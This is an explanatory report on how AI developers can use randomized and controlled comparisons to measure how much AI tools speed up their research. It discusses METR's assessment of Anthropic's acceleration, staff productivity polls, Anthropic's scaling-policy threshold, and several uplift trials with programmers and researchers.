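# Controlled comparisons inside AI developers for measuring how much AI tools speed up research

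## What is being compared, and with what?

Companies that develop AI models use them in their own research to write code, set up experiments and go through the results. Several developers and outside assessors say that this speeds up research. The size of the speedup depends on how fast the same company would have moved without these tools. A controlled comparison gives evidence on that by withholding a tool from some people, teams or tasks and comparing their results with the results of those that have it.

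Most of the published evidence has no such comparison group, including the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main findings that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that most of the current acceleration is probably due to the company's use of AI, though other causes likely played a large role in late 2025. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the work, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development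 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

It is hard to tell how much AI tools speed up research because a company that adopts better tools also makes other changes in the same months. It hires, buys more compute (the processing power used to train and run models), drops methods that did not work, and adopts new ones. If its models then improve faster, the improvement reflects all these changes together. METR was confident that it could rule out one of them, faster growth in training compute, but ruling out causes one at a time only works for causes somebody has thought of.

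### Eight teams and a new tool

In this example, a company has eight research teams, A to H, and gives four of them a new AI tool. It counts the experiments each team finishes in a quarter. The table shows invented counts for every team, both without the tool and with it. A real company could observe only one of the two counts for each team, because a team either has the tool that quarter or doesn't.

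| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| With the tool | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 12 |

The treatment effect is the difference between a team's two numbers, here two experiments a quarter. Real effects vary from team to team, so studies usually estimate the average. But in any one quarter a team either has the tool or does not, so one of its two numbers is always missing. The missing number, called the counterfactual, is what the team would have done in that quarter under the other condition. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) cites the statistician Paul Holland's name for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Comparing team A with itself a year earlier does not solve the problem, because the hiring and the new compute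 came in between. The stand-in for the missing number has to come from other teams in the same quarter, so the estimate depends on how the company picks them.

Suppose the company asks who would like the tool, and the four busiest teams, A to D, volunteer. They average 14.5 experiments with the tool, while the other four teams average 7.5 without it. Teams A to D would have averaged five more experiments than the others even without the tool, so it accounts for only two of the seven-experiment gap. This error is called selection bias, and it can also understate the tool's effect if struggling teams are the ones that ask for help.

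Suppose instead that someone draws four of the eight teams at random, and those teams get the tool whether or not they asked for it. There are 70 equally likely ways to draw four teams from eight, and each team is in the treatment group in exactly half of them. Averaged over the 70 draws, the gap between the treatment and control groups is therefore two experiments, which is the true effect. Nobody has to measure keenness, talent or the quality of a team's manager, because random assignment balances these on average, along with anything else nobody recorded.

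The words "on average" matter because the company makes only one draw. If the slips come out B, E, F and H, the treated teams and the controls both average 11 experiments, and the tool appears to have no effect. If they come out A, C, E and H, the gap is 2.5 experiments. One of the 70 possible draws selects the same teams that volunteered, giving a gap of seven.

A confidence interval expresses the size of this luck as a range around the estimate. For the draw A, C, E and H, the variance of the results is 12.25 among the treated teams and 7.58 among the controls. The usual formula divides each variance by the number of teams in the group, adds the two and takes the square root: √(12.25/4 + 7.58/4), or about 2.2. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that distance on either side of the estimate, from about −1.9 to 6.9. Over many random assignments, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way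 would contain the true effect. Athey and Imbens note that the formula relies on a large-sample approximation, so with only eight teams a careful analyst would report a wider interval.

An older check, due to the statistician R. A. Fisher, needs no approximation. It starts by assuming that the tool has no effect on any team. Each team would then have finished the same number of experiments in either group, so we can use the observed counts to recompute the gap for all 70 possible draws. In this example, 24 of the draws give a gap of 2.5 or more in either direction, so a tool with no effect would produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

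The figures are uncertain even though the company has only eight teams and has counted the output of every one. Athey and Imbens explain why, using an experiment on ten people, five of them treated. Even if those ten are the entire population of interest, the effect is uncertain because each person is observed only with or without the treatment, which leaves half of the numbers that define the effect unobserved.

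The interval does not account for error from a bad comparison. When the same formula is applied to the four volunteers and the four teams that stayed out, the interval runs from 5.2 to 8.8. It is much narrower than the one from the random draw, and it excludes the true effect of two. Similarly, METR's figure of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects uncertainty about how much faster the scores grew, not about how much of the growth AI caused.

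The company can rule out some unlucky draws. If last year's records put the teams in roughly the order of the table, it can draw two teams from the top four and two from the bottom four. This makes the volunteers' line-up impossible. The estimate is still right on average, and its typical error (the standard deviation over the possible draws) falls from about 2.1 experiments to 0.9. Athey and Imbens recommend this kind of grouping, called stratification, with at least two treated and two untreated units in each group.

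This comparison assumes that giving the tool to one team does not affect the other teams' output, which is doubtful when colleagues share code. Even a valid result for these eight teams in this quarter would not necessarily hold at another company or with next year's tool.

### Task, person, team, company

So far the outcome has been the number of finished experiments, but experiments are only part of a research company's work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as a sequence of stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, mostly by writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. They run the experiments, often on many machines from a shared pool of compute, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which feed new ideas. A coding tool mainly affects the design stage, and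 its effect on research as a whole depends on what happens at the other stages.

The size of an effect depends on the level at which it is measured. The narrowest level is a single task, such as how long an engineer takes to fix a given fault in the training code with and without the tool. A person's month contains many tasks, including some that the tool doesn't help with. If coding fills half of a researcher's week and the other half can't go any faster, even instantaneous coding would only double what she gets done. People also change what they work on once some tasks take less time, and part of the extra output may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

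Within a team, one member's output becomes another member's input. An engineer who writes twice as much code also gives colleagues twice as much to review, and a study that follows only the engineer will miss the extra reviewing. For the company as a whole, the outcome of interest is how quickly its models improve. Random assignment inside the company can't measure the effect on that outcome, because there is only one company to assign. Athey and Imbens give the example of a merger, where no randomized experiment can show how one particular firm would have fared without it. A study within one developer can measure effects on tasks, people and teams by experiment, but has to infer the effect on the company.

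Two terms distinguish these levels. Uplift is the output of a person or team with AI, divided by what the same person or team would produce without it. It is a treatment effect written as a ratio, and in the example the average team's uplift is 12/10, or 1.2. Research acceleration is a company's rate of research progress with AI, divided by the rate it would have had without AI. An uplift of 1.2 in every team does not imply a research acceleration of 1.2, because twenty per cent more experiments may not produce twenty per cent more progress. The tool also adds no compute to run the extra experiments.

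A calculation by Kwa (2026) shows how much these measures can differ. Kwa, a METR researcher, presents it as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the new code is as good as the old. In a standard economic model of production, researcher uplift is then 8 raised to the power of one half, or about 2.8. He then estimated the uplift for the whole company at about 1.8, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour counts for a little more than half of research input and compute for the rest. An eightfold increase in code is thus consistent with a 2.8-fold uplift for researchers and a 1.8-fold uplift for the company. However, none of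 the three figures came from a comparison with a control group, and the last two depend on the assumptions. If AI-written code is much wordier than human code, for instance, both are lower.

The gap between staff reports and company-level estimates is even larger. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort. It also held that an individual's gain is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two figures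 also have different baselines. The employees compared their work with imagined work without any AI, whereas METR compared the company with its own pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when AI tools were already in use.

### Three families of design

Whatever the level, someone has to choose the unit of randomization, which is what gets randomly assigned to treatment or control. The designs that a single company can use differ mainly in this unit and in timing.

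In a trial on single tasks, researchers randomly decide for each task whether the person doing it may use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial of this kind that METR ran with programmers on open-source software. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each item on a programmer's list, except for 25 early items. Tasks are plentiful, and each person works both with and without AI, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. Chan and colleagues propose a related comparison for AI research, with humans alone, AI alone and the two together doing the same kinds of task. They warn that it takes substantial effort and that the differences between the three will depend on the tasks chosen, since well-defined work favours AI alone and long, ambiguous projects favour collaboration.

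A randomized rollout gives the tool to randomly chosen people or whole teams. A company that already plans to buy licences can hand out the first batch at random, as in the eight-team example, and observe ordinary work over weeks or months. Such trials can be large. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a literature review, cites randomized trials at three firms with a total of 4,867 programmers. Assigning whole teams helps prevent programmers without the tool from benefiting from a colleague who has it. Athey and Imbens describe school trials that treat entire classrooms for the same reason, because pupils influence one another. But assigning teams makes the experiment smaller, since a company with eight teams of ten people has only eight units to assign instead of eighty.

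In a staggered rollout, every team gets the tool, but at different dates. Teams A and E might start in January, B and F in April, and the rest later in the year, with the teams still waiting serving as controls. The usual analysis, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the waiting teams from the change in the teams that have started. Managers tend to accept this more easily than a trial that shuts some teams out, and many companies introduce software in stages anyway. If a lottery sets the dates, the comparison is still randomized. If managers set them, the keen teams may well go first, and the result then depends on the assumption that early and late starters would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

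## How is progress attributed to AI without a control group?

METR published no controlled comparison in its assessment of Anthropic. It asked whether the company's models were improving faster than they used to, and then how much of the change came from AI. METR could largely answer the first question from test scores and dates. To answer the second, it had to judge how fast Anthropic would have moved if it had kept hiring and buying compute through 2026 but got no further help from its own models.

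### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by domain, historical figures on algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code counts, spending on AI agents and staff surveys broken down by team. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews were limited to a scope agreed in advance.

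Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. McCandlish, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, added that they were commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Full publication might not have settled the question, because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

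### A steeper line

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. That range is subjective, and some members of the team disagreed among themselves, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

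The slope depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, with most near two. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look bigger, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The headline figure also relies on three unreleased models, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026 according to The Indian Express.

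The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump in scores. After allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. This is compatible with METR's finding that training compute did not start growing faster, since a company can increase its compute at a steady rate and still concentrate it in occasional large runs. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. If he is right, Ord's objection does not overturn METR's conclusion, but outsiders cannot examine the main evidence for it. Rodriguez also mentions an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, who tested the finding on public data, expecting to cast doubt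 on it, and came away convinced.

METR gives more reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. In the other direction, some growth rates rose again recently, and the index has at times understated the growth in what models can do in practice.

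### From the line to 80%

An acceleration in AI capability does not show whether AI tools caused it. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the original index, looked for earlier accelerations in four measures of AI capability. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them and attributed it to the development of reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering.

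METR considered causes other than AI for the acceleration in scores. Training compute pushes scores up every year, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had begun to grow faster, and METR was confident from Anthropic's figures that it had not. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez, none of them explains why it lasted.

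The published case for AI as the main cause is weaker. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas, and some saw early signs of models doing substantial research on their own. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since the index began rising faster at about the time Claude could write code unaided for hours. But the index partly measures programming ability, the supposed cause of the acceleration, so a better training method could produce the same pattern by making Claude a better programmer and raising the benchmark scores at the same time.

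METR guessed from several kinds of data that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, but the kinds of data in METR's summary do not include a group of staff who worked without the newer models, and the 80% has no confidence interval. To calculate the share, METR would have needed to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which cannot be observed.

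It is also unclear what 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration amounts to. If the shares add, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and AI alone would have taken the company to 1.72 times its old pace. But causes of growth often multiply, in which case the shares belong on a logarithmic scale. AI then contributes a factor of 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or 1.67, and the other causes contribute a factor of 1.9 to the power of 0.2, or 1.14. If the shares add, other causes alone would have brought the company to 1.18 times its old pace, so research acceleration is 1.9 divided by 1.18, or 1.61.

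These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The table shows AI's contribution at both ends of METR's range and at its benchmark estimate, calculated first with additive shares and then on the log scale.

| | Pace 1.3 times the old | Pace 1.9 times the old | Pace 3 times the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half due to AI | 1.15 or 1.14 | 1.45 or 1.38 | 2.00 or 1.73 |
| 80% due to AI | 1.24 or 1.23 | 1.72 or 1.67 | 2.60 or 2.41 |

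These figures all describe extra help from AI since October 2025, so the effect of AI compared with no AI would be larger.

### Asking the staff

Without a control group, developers can still ask employees to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. It is double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR gave the polls little weight, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

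The question is also harder to answer than it looks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean. On one straightforward reading, AI would have to help Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The post finds a gain of that size very unlikely. On the same reading, the newer polls would imply a twelvefold speedup. Someone who answers "12" on Slack may well be thinking only of the tasks that AI sped up most.

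In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes the high figures more seriously. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' labour, because labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one input to better models. Her rough estimate is a tenfold gain, close to what the staff reported. But she stresses that substantially more or less is plausible, so her estimate would also have been consistent with a poll result of 6 or 20, and the match adds little to the case that overall progress has doubled.

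Anthropic had relied on staff answers before. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people about how AI was changing their work, as Shibu (2025) describes in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. It used another internal survey in its February 2026 risk report, and in May METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and it objected to the sample size, to how finely the questions distinguished between answers, and to the framing. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the risk report gave only a summary of the survey results, so readers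 could not check the survey for themselves.

Counting code avoids relying on self-reports, but it still lacks a control group. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that its own eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety and security commitments that depend on what the company's models can do, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, the company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

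In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

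The published estimates rose within weeks. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes its tests of the model. It estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in that card and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes the newer unreleased models, Infobae explains.

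Whether 1.9 or "about twice" meets the test depends on what the pace is compared with and how much of the speedup must come from AI. The August statement compares Anthropic with itself without AI, while the policy compares it with its own past. If good ideas are getting harder to find, the pace without AI might have fallen to 0.9 times the old pace, and 1.9 times the old pace would then be 2.1 times the pace without AI. The test's second condition can be read in two ways. If AI by itself must double the pace, and it accounts for 80% of the acceleration, total progress must reach 2.25 times the old rate if shares are additive, or 2.38 times if they are calculated on the log scale. If AI only has to be a plausible explanation for the doubling, twice the old rate is enough. Cotra concluded from the policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had probably met the test.

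Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company said in a later filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, citing both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its speed and of where it stands against the policy. The filing covers where the company stands, but an outsider would need the analysis of speed to see how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from everything else.

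### What a control group would add

Random assignment would help most with the 80% figure, because new hires, new data and better training methods would affect treated and control teams alike. Control teams could still use AI. METR's baseline already includes AI use, so the matching control group would use the models available in October 2025 while other teams used the current ones.

Suppose the teams with current models produced 1.2 times as much as the controls. In Cotra's simplest model, labour and compute for experiments count equally, so progress in algorithms would speed up by a factor of the square root of 1.2, or about 1.1. A claim that AI had sped up the whole company by a factor of 1.67 would then be very hard to defend. If the teams had instead produced ten times as much, that claim would be much easier to believe, though extending the result from the teams to the company would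 still depend on the model. Testing Anthropic's own threshold would require a stricter control group, with almost no AI, because the threshold's baseline is the period before AI contributed much. The same trial could test the polls by asking participants to estimate their gain before they see the results.

A controlled trial would not improve the 1.9 figure, because that figure describes how the scores moved, regardless of the cause. Ord's objection, the lower figure for all developers' models and the doubt about messy tasks all concern the index, and better benchmarks or more models would help there. A trial run in one quarter also could not confirm METR's tentative finding that no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress over the next twelve months. METR changed its view of those bottlenecks several times during the eleven weeks, as Anthropic gave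 it more detailed information.

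## What do trials on single tasks show?

A trial on single tasks is usually the quickest way for a company to get a control group, because a task takes hours and a rollout takes months. Researchers run two kinds of these trials, which differ in what they hold constant.

In a within-person trial, such as METR's with open-source programmers, researchers randomly choose which of each participant's own tasks allow AI. This holds the person constant, but the tasks differ because a participant who has already solved a problem can't repeat it afresh under the other condition. One condition may therefore get harder tasks by chance. In a fixed-task trial, everyone does the same task, and researchers randomly assign each person a tool. This holds difficulty constant, but the people differ, so one group may get faster engineers by chance.

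The choice also affects how widely the result applies. A within-person trial covers many real tasks, but often only a few people, who may be unusual. A fixed-task trial can include more people, because each gives up only an afternoon or a day, but its result comes from a single task, which has to be short enough to finish and clear enough to score.

### Percentages from a regression

Completion times vary widely, even on a single task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google trial in which times on one task ranged from 4.4 to 271.1 minutes. A few very slow participants can greatly raise an ordinary average, so researchers analyse the logarithm of the time, which turns ratios into differences. Cutting a task from 30 minutes to 24 lowers the natural logarithm by 0.22, as does cutting one from five hours to four.

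The regression, in its simplest form, is

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × difficulty + error

where AI is 1 if the participant could use the tool and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the average gap in log time between the two conditions at equal difficulty. To turn it into a percentage, the analyst raises *e* to the power b and subtracts 1. If b is −0.22, the result is −20%, so tasks take a fifth less time. That is an uplift of 1.25, because someone who needs four hours instead of five gets through 1.25 times as much work.

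The difficulty term reduces the effect of chance assigning harder tasks to one group, much as stratification did in the eight-team example. Difficulty has to be rated before assignment, because the tool could influence a later rating. In a fixed-task trial, the analyst replaces difficulty with facts about the person, such as seniority.

On the log scale, every task counts equally, however long it is. Suppose AI halves the time for nine one-hour tasks but lengthens a 20-hour task to 26 hours. The regression would give an estimated saving of about 45%, although total working time rose by 5%. The two measures agree only if AI changes the time for short and long tasks by about the same proportion.

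### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

METR's within-person trial, which ran from February to June 2025, was the first independent randomized trial among the studies reviewed in *Vibe Coding* (2026). The rest relied heavily on vendors' claims and self-reports. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

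In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the programmers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI, before METR randomized the tasks. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

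The participants finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 40%. After the study, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The programmers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which they couldn't observe because they did each task only once. Anthropic's staff faced the same difficulty in the Slack polls. The trial shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, but with only sixteen programmers and early-2025 tools, it can't show how far off the newer poll answers are.

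A plain comparison of average times gives an increase of 34%, but the regression gives 19% because it corrects for differences in task difficulty. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts of how long they would take without it.

The groups were also uneven in size, with 136 finished tasks in the AI condition and 110 in the other. Fair coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. The programmers could have caused the imbalance by abandoning more tasks when they couldn't use AI, which would bias the result if they gave up on the hardest ones. METR found a similar slowdown among programmers who had not accidentally left out any tasks. The tasks that programmers dropped on purpose did not appear to differ in a way that would explain the result.

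METR checked screen recordings to see whether participants had followed their assignment, and found forbidden AI use in three of 54. When AI was allowed, the programmers did not use it in 16.4% of the recorded tasks. The 19% is therefore an intention-to-treat effect, which compares tasks by their random assignment regardless of whether the programmers used AI. It measures the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than of using it on every task.

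METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown in all. It found evidence for five of them:

- The programmers were too optimistic about what AI could do for them.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The tools were unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions.
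- The tools lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The evidence was against six other explanations, including unfamiliarity with the editor and the choice of statistical method. It was mixed, unclear or absent for the remaining ten. One of these was that people who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to sign up, and another was that AI led the programmers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but those who noticed their tasks growing were slowed down less. METR warned against relying on any one of these findings, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

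One participant, who maintains a JavaScript project that imitates a web browser's engine, published an account of his 19 tasks. He could use AI on nine of them. One of those nine, a performance problem he had expected to solve in half an hour, took more than four hours. The AI agent didn't follow the project's style, even with many examples in neighbouring folders, and it wrote code for web standards from outdated memory instead of reading the current text. He wrote that getting the agent to do repetitive work was more fun than doing it by hand, but he didn't think it was faster. Without AI, he coded with no distractions, knowing that the screen recorder was running.

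He wondered whether METR's random assignment had happened to allow AI on tasks that would have gone even worse without it. But his forecasts were also wrong in both directions on tasks without AI, and he concluded that the pooled result was more trustworthy than his impression of any one task. He had worked on one task at a time, and he expected larger gains from running several agents at once, which the trial was not designed to measure.

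The interval of 2% to 40% accounts for chance variation among these programmers and tasks, but not for how much the effect might differ in another setting. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates this by assuming that the effects of AI tools vary between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under this assumption, repeated trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability that AI slows programmers down on average is between 66% and 79%. The range depends heavily on the assumption, but it is a reason not to apply METR's 19% to a company with different staff, code and tools.

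### One logging task at Google

Google's trial comes closer to the setting this report covers because Google develops its own AI models, although the task was ordinary software engineering, not AI research. In the summer of 2024, Paradis and colleagues recruited 96 full-time engineers and trained them all to use three AI features of Google's internal code editor. One completed code as the engineer typed, another adapted pasted code to the surrounding code, and the third wrote code from instructions in plain English. The researchers then randomly assigned each engineer to switch the features on or off.

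Every participant got the same ten files, containing 474 lines of code, and had to add a service that recorded messages from a made-up product. The task counted as finished when the code passed all its tests. The researchers took the times from activity logs instead of relying on self-reported hours, as METR did.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and the others took 114, a difference of 16%. The regression's best estimate is a somewhat larger saving of 21% (a coefficient of −0.24). The coefficient's 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.03, or from 40% less time to 3% more, so the trial doesn't rule out a very small slowdown.

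By chance, 44% of the engineers in this trial's AI group said they coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group. These engineers finished the task about a third faster than the others, whichever group they were in. The estimated time saving from AI is 26% without adjusting for this difference and 21% in the preferred regression, which adjusts for it.

Google's interval barely overlaps with METR's, so luck alone probably doesn't explain why AI tools sped up Google's engineers and slowed down METR's programmers. Google's engineers edited code they had never seen, whereas METR's programmers had known theirs for years, and METR found that familiarity made the slowdown worse. But the tools, tasks and people also differed, so comparing the two trials can't isolate the cause.

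Google based its trial on an earlier one by Peng and colleagues, which had found a larger effect. In that trial, 95 programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub's Copilot assistant needed 56% less time. Paradis and colleagues think the effect was larger most likely because the participants came from a freelancing platform. METR points to the task, because a basic web server is the kind of program that appears many times in AI models' training data.

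Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating their own team's tools risks bias. A separate team recruited the participants, but Google's intellectual property rules made it difficult to hand the whole study to outsiders. They also note that real engineering problems often have no definitive solution, unlike a task with a set of tests to pass.

### Two Claude models and one training script

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave all participants the same AI research task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Such a script trains an existing model further on new data. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work each.

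The participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts and does not necessarily represent the organisation's view. The pilot tested a method on a single task, so its result is a first estimate for this kind of work and does not measure the speedup for research in general.

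The pilot fixes the working time and lets the result vary, which avoids the problem of how to count people who never finish. The speedup of 1.8 therefore describes how much sooner people reached a given result, not how much better their final result was. Suppose the script originally took 60 minutes to run. The Opus 4.6 group gets it down to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. The Fable 5 group gets there after 4.4 hours, finds few improvements after that, and finishes at 18 minutes. The speedup is still 1.8, but the Fable 5 group's final script takes only 10% less time to run than the Opus 4.6 group's. A different target could also give a different speedup, since one model may be better at the easy early improvements and the other at the hard late ones.

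The pilot also avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR had tried to repeat its early-2025 experiment with newer tools but judged the data unreliable, mainly because more programmers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

The drawback is that the result is a relative uplift, the gain from one model divided by the gain from another. The pilot's ratio of 1.8 is compatible with different uplifts over no AI. If Opus 4.6 lets people reach the target twice as fast as they would unaided, Fable 5 lets them reach it 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 doesn't help at all, the figure for Fable 5 is 1.8. If Opus 4.6 slows people down as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's programmers, it is about 1.5. For some targets the uplift over no AI may not exist, because an unaided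 person might never reach them.

METR's claim about Anthropic is also about a gain relative to October 2025. But Opus 4.6 is newer than the October models, so a trial with those models as the baseline could well show a larger speedup.

A company could repeat the trial with each new model and multiply the results. If the next model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5 on this script, it would be 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. This works only if every trial uses the same task and target, and if participants haven't learned the solution in the meantime. The script's speed also has a limit, and once a model reaches it, later models can't improve on the result. The trials could measure the speedup over working without AI only if at least one of them included people working without it.

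The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests estimating that baseline instead. Someone would estimate how long each task in a set takes a person without AI, and the company would then time people doing the tasks with the latest model. The post puts the cost at about $10,000 per new model for fifty tasks that average an hour each, and perhaps ten times as much for experts in a field such as AI research. Errors in the estimates would carry over to the uplift over no AI, so if the estimates were all 20% too high, every uplift would be 20% too high. But the error would cancel when the company compared two models, since both uplifts would use the same estimates.

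### Work outside the task

In all these trials, the participants knew what to work on before timing began. Researchers also spend time deciding what to work on, and current models seem to help less with that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, has brought large gains where a program can check the answer. Speeding up a script suits this method because the script's running time is easy to measure. The method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

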